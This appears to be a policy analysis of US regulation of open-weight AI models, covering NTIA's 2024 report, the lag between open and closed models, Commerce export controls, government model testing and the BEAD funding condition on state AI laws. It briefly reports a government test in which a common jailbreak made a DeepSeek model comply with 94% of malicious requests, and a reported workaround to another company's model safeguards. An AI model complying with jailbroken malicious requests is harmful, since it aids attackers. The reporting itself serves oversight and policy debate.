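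The last row shows the reasoning best. If the materials are already tightly controlled and an ordinary person could still make the weapon, the model is the only thing left to restrict. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to agencies with expertise in each risk. It also admitted that the federal government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. In July 2024, open-weight models were therefore unrestricted, and the monitoring was still only proposed.

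### The problem of recall

Waiting for evidence is reasonable with most products because a government can order a recall, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, told NTIA in its comment that open release is irreversible. The French company Mistral had already released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to shut down. If officials discover a dangerous capability a month after such a release, they can warn people and prepare defenses, but everyone who downloaded the model still has it.

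NTIA agreed that model weights are difficult to "un-release", and wrote that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after a dangerous model had been released.

NTIA proposed watching closed models, which usually reach a new capability before open models do. It called the interval between the two the "policymaking runway". If a closed model gains the ability to find serious software flaws in January and open models normally catch up by July, the government has about six months to restrict the release of open models with that ability or to get the flaws fixed. NTIA also wanted criteria for testing some models before their developers published the weights.

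This is a good but partial answer, because it replaces an impossible job, recalling weights, with a difficult one. Testers have to find the capability soon after it appears in a closed model, and an agency with the legal power to restrict weights has to act before an open model catches up. NTIA suggested that export control law might supply that power but did not examine the question in detail. The plan also assumes that a closed model reaches the capability first and that the open developer who follows is subject to US law.

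The groups that welcomed the report focused on other issues. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, called it an important landmark and said that many of the arguments for restriction lacked concrete evidence. He valued its flexibility because rules for a fast-changing technology need to change as people learn more. However, changing the rules later cannot reverse a decision to publish weights.

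The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, praised the report's focus on marginal risk, which it had asked for in its March comments (Open Technology Institute, 2024). In *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance* (2024), its policy director, Prem Trivedi, also endorsed the call to collect evidence rigorously and said that the report had recognized the varied benefits of open models. Both groups had good grounds for their views of the evidence available in 2024, but neither explained in its statement what government should do if the evidence came too late.

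### From monitoring to promotion

Davidson told Axios he hoped the approach would last because it had support in both parties. It partly did. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, but his administration supported open models more strongly than NTIA had.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and calls for government to create "a supportive environment" for open models (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It gives some of the same reasons as NTIA: startups can build on open models without depending on one supplier, businesses can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics can do rigorous research. It adds a more competitive reason, that American open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value".

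In NTIA's terms, this was a move from the second policy to the third. The passage has no thresholds and does not mention restricting weights later. It gave NTIA, which had advised the President on whether to restrict open models, the single task of bringing stakeholders together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

The idea of restricting open-weight models did not go away entirely. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in the summer of 2026 "Washington debated a ban and declined it".

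### The runway in late 2026

NTIA had predicted that open models would match the abilities of leading closed ones "within months or years", and it now takes months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

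Other measures show a somewhat longer lag. Mozilla, which favors open models, put it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Cyber skills are closer to the concerns behind the 2023 order. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well on these skills as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

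The order gave NTIA 270 days just to write its report, nearly three times Kimi's lag. Writing and enforcing a restriction would usually take longer still. A June 2026 order by Trump may give the government slightly more time, because it asks companies to voluntarily provide access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

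NTIA's advice to measure the lag has therefore held up much better than its judgments about risk, which described the models of mid-2024. NTIA barely discussed the evasion of human control, one of the three dangers in the order, because AI agents at the time could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. By August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, considered GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its business. NTIA had also warned that models much better at multi-step reasoning might change its finding on weapons. The 2024 finding is therefore not evidence about the models of 2026. This does not prove that open weights now carry a large marginal risk, because closed models have also improved and NTIA's method compares the two.

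The nationality of the leading developers matters at least as much. NTIA observed that if other countries did not restrict weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. A Chinese model is 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's is 177 days behind, so a US ban on publishing weights would stop Amazon from releasing its model but leave the more capable Chinese model available to download.

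## How the Commerce Department has divided its AI work since 2023

President Biden's 2023 executive order gave the Commerce Department many AI tasks besides a report on open-weight models. NTIA handled policy advice, NIST wrote guidelines, and BIS prepared binding rules for companies. The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce announced two days after Biden signed the order, took on testing.

| Body | Work following the 2023 order | Force |
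| --- | --- | --- |
| NTIA | Recommend a policy on open-weight models | Advice to the President |
| NIST | Write guidelines for developing, testing and auditing AI | Voluntary |
| AI Safety Institute | Test advanced models and advise developers on preventing misuse | Voluntary, by agreement with developers |
| BIS | Collect reports from developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters | Mandatory |

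In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it never finalized the rule. It also ran export controls under a separate statute, so they did not depend on the order.

In February 2024, Davidson told the State of the Net audience that the AI Safety Institute would be "an enduring institution for the US". He said that NTIA was working closely with NIST and that there was "plenty of work to go around". He expected NTIA to work with the institute on NTIA's own assignments from the order.

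### Open weights across the four bodies

In July 2024, NTIA advised the government to leave US companies free to publish the weights of large AI models, while collecting evidence in case that policy had to change.

The AI Safety Institute released draft guidance on misuse a few days before NTIA published its report. The institute asked developers to work out how someone might misuse a model, test for those dangers, and put safeguards in place before release. The guidance is compatible with NTIA's position, because NTIA was advising the government and the institute was advising developers. But some of the usual safeguards, such as watching for suspicious accounts and closing them, are useless once people can run the model on their own computers. In a second draft, in January 2025, the institute emphasized marginal risk more, which is the comparison at the center of NTIA's report.

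The institute could also have tested the model if the company agreed. Its best-known tests in late 2024 were of closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which partly suited NTIA's plan to use closed models as an early warning. In September 2025 the institute, by then renamed, published tests of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, testers got one of them to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. These figures don't measure marginal risk, because a model can comply with a request and still give no more help than a web search.

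BIS could restrict exports, and in January 2025 it issued a rule extending export controls to model weights. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. The reasoning was much the same as NTIA's, that there is little point in controlling a model when anyone can download a better one.

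Under the rule, the company could have posted its private weights online for anyone, including users in China, even though it might have needed a license to send them to one customer in Brazil. The exemption for published weights matched NTIA's advice, but this is weak evidence of NTIA's influence because export rules already excluded most published information.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, a June 2026 analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, still described this as a policy of non-enforcement, so BIS apparently did not formally repeal the rule quickly.

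### Testing and export controls under Trump

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, the day Davidson left. NTIA, NIST and BIS kept their statutory powers but lost the assignments in the table. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He narrowed its focus to demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and asked it to assess foreign models. It stayed within NIST and still relied on voluntary agreements with developers.

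Government testing of AI expanded in 2026 but remained voluntary for companies. In July, NIST introduced a platform that uses data unavailable elsewhere to grade models in selected areas, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). In August, the administration finalized voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking abilities. Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) that Trump's team would discuss the tests with the companies and that the White House had invited Anthropic to a meeting about them. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House had not published the testing framework. Outsiders therefore could not judge how demanding the tests were. Voluntary tests with unpublished criteria fall far short of the independent audits that NTIA had recommended.

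Export controls became much more forceful. On June 12, 2026, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown cites public reports that another US company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that would give users their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 requirement for a list of trusted partners. S&P Global (2026) described the controls as temporary and reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the original decision and that the law did not require them to.

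The letter matters for open weights because NTIA had suggested in 2024 that export control law might allow the government to restrict a dangerous model. Lutnick showed that Commerce could use that power by letter, without spending months on a rule. It is less clear whether the letter was legal. BIS had treated remote use of software as outside export controls in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the letter. The letter worked because Anthropic could switch its models off, which the developer of a model with published weights cannot do.

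BIS's next major AI rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Without the rule, a Chinese developer of open-weight models might avoid the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in another country. The rule could therefore slow the foreign developers that a US ban on publishing weights would not cover, although it does not affect models they have already released.

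The division of labor had become harder to follow by then. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

### How NTIA gained a financial lever

Arielle Roth, a former aide to Senator Ted Cruz, took over NTIA in July 2025. The agency had just restructured BEAD. It dropped the Biden administration's preference for fiber-optic cable, made states choose winners again based on the lowest bids, and withdrew its approval for uses other than building networks, such as digital literacy classes. States' plans became cheaper, leaving about $21 billion in non-deployment funds.

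On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that tied this money to state AI laws. McGrail (2026) quotes the main provision in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, under which states with "onerous AI laws" were to be ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Commerce had 90 days to publish a notice setting out the conditions and an evaluation identifying onerous state laws.

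That evaluation was supposed to start several other processes. Commerce would refer laws on its list to a new Justice Department task force, which could challenge them in court. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) cites the lack of a list as one reason the task force had not yet sued anyone. The FCC was also due to consider a national disclosure standard for AI that would override conflicting state laws, but only after Commerce had identified those laws.

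The administration argued that state AI laws were becoming unmanageable. At the signing, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said there were more than 1,000 state AI bills, over 100 of which had passed, and called the result a "confusing patchwork", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025). Trump argued that if companies needed 50 approvals from 50 states, one hostile state could stop them. Incompas, a trade association for telecom and technology companies, also said the patchwork threatened American innovation.

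This argument has some merit. A company usually offers the same model throughout the country, so the strictest state can set the rule for everyone, and small developers struggle most to track 50 legislatures. But most of the 1,000 bills had not passed, and the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois overlap considerably. More importantly, withholding broadband money would not create the single federal standard Sacks wanted. It would discourage states from regulating when Congress had passed nothing to replace their laws. Doris Matsui, the California Democrat who had sponsored NTIA's reauthorization bill, made this objection on the day of the signing and called the order "illegal federal coercion".

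### Whether the broadband law allows the condition

The order relies on subsections (e) and (f) of 47 U.S.C. 1702, which governs BEAD. Under subsection (e), NTIA must decide whether a state's proposed use of the money is "in the public interest" and serves the act's purposes. Subsection (f) lists the permitted uses and ends with any use that the Assistant Secretary finds "necessary" for the program's goals.

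The administration implicitly argues that people want fast internet connections partly to use AI. If state laws hold AI back, fewer people will use the networks that BEAD pays for, and the program will achieve less. NTIA may therefore consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether funding that state is in the public interest.

McGrail, who works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and served at Commerce under Biden, thinks states have the better case. His basic objection is that NTIA's task under subsection (e) is to judge a proposed use of money. If a state wants to buy laptops for people who cannot afford them, NTIA can ask whether they need laptops and whether the price is fair. The state's rules on AI audits have no obvious bearing on either question.

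He also points out that Congress set each state's share by a formula based mainly on how many places lacked broadband, and required NTIA to redistribute unused money by the same formula. Those rules would mean little if NTIA could deny a state its share because the agency disliked an unrelated state law. The administration's argument also has no clear limit. Cryptocurrency uses the internet too, so by the same reasoning NTIA could withhold money from states that regulate cryptocurrency strictly.

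Even if a court found the BEAD statute ambiguous, other principles would favor the states because the statute never mentions AI. Courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance, and states must be able to see the conditions on a federal grant before they accept it.

The claim that the condition is unconstitutionally coercive is weaker. In 2012, the Supreme Court rejected a threat to withhold federal money worth more than 10% of a state's budget. McGrail estimates that even the most exposed states would lose only about 2% to 3% of annual spending. West Virginia's non-deployment funds equal about 2.8% of its $20.4 billion budget, and it would lose them only once.

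The states' reading of the text seems clearly stronger. "Public interest" is a broad phrase, but here it describes the use of a grant, and the administration needs it to cover everything else a state does that might affect demand for broadband. The states' harder problem may be getting a court to decide the question. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies and sent disputes to a single court in Washington, which must uphold a decision unless it finds corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could reply that a decision beyond NTIA's authority is not a BEAD decision, but the Supreme Court has recently read that kind of exception narrowly.

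### From the missed deadline to November 2026

Commerce's notice on AI laws was due on March 11, 2026. Shortly before that, Roth postponed separate guidance on how states could spend nondeployment BEAD funds. She attributed the delay to "an extraordinary level of interest and feedback", including 188 written comments, according to StateScoop's *NTIA delays releasing guidance on how states can use 'nondeployment' BEAD funds*. By April 24, Commerce had published neither the notice nor its evaluation of state laws, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). It appears not to have published the list by early December either.

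Roth addressed the AI condition at a House hearing on June 30. She told Matsui that broadband and AI had a "symbiotic relationship", which is close to the order's theory. But she said NTIA had made "no final decision" on the notice and promised that it would "comply with the law", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Her answer allowed for either a strict condition or a very weak one, since the order applies only as far as federal law allows. Matsui replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

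Roth had told the hearing that guidance on the remaining money would come "this summer". On September 3, NTIA announced a new round of network building for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. Roll Call reported that other uses would await "subsequent guidance". The order's AI condition covers non-deployment funds, so as the order is worded, a state with an onerous AI law could still take part in the new round.

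NTIA said it first needed to know what that round would cost. According to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026), the process could take up to 97 days to settle the list of eligible places, 90 for bidding and 90 for NTIA's review. If each stage took the full time, the process would end in June 2027. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for other uses, and therefore for the AI condition.

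The delay also weakened the threat. Withholding money pressures a state only if it can expect payment for changing its law, and NTIA was not releasing these funds for other uses even to states without AI laws. Republicans had begun to complain. Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana joined Democrats in a September letter asking for the guidance, as Keith reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

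In early November, California accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD money but wrote to Commerce that the grant's terms were vague and did not override state laws. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration gave the letter little weight. Advocacy groups had urged California to refuse the money because they feared the state would lose control over its own regulations. A state could face a similar choice if NTIA ever enforces the AI condition.

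### Could audit and disclosure laws count as onerous?

The laws that Trump's order required Commerce to identify may include the kind NTIA itself had recommended in 2024. At a minimum, Commerce had to identify laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose or report information in a way that violates the Constitution. It could also list other laws that conflicted with the administration's policy of keeping regulation light.

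A disclosure law would not automatically meet the second description. Courts often let governments require plain factual statements about a product, as with food labels, so a "nutrition label" for AI might well survive. A company would have a better argument against a law that made it publish contested judgments about its model's dangers. An early draft of the order attacked California's disclosure law, SB 53, by name. Broadband Breakfast reported that the White House removed that paragraph before Trump signed the order. The removal did not exempt the law.

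Illinois's audit law raises a similar problem because it also requires disclosure. Its supporters could argue that it checks whether companies follow their own safety plans and does not control what a model tells users. That is a good answer to the first description, but Commerce could still decide that annual audits were too burdensome.

Bias audits are probably the most exposed to the order. According to ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), the order treats laws against algorithmic discrimination as a way of forcing models to change truthful outputs, and bias testing, impact assessments and transparency rules are likely targets. An audit that only measures whether hiring software rejects more disabled applicants doesn't change any outputs, so the administration's objection applies more directly if the law also requires the company to correct the difference. In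 July 2026, a federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination even though the state had already repealed it, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

Without a list from Commerce, a legislator considering an audit bill could not know whether passing it would cost the state broadband money. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states were nonetheless increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, though with narrower bills than before. He attributed the narrower bills to governors who had thought earlier ones too hard on the industry.
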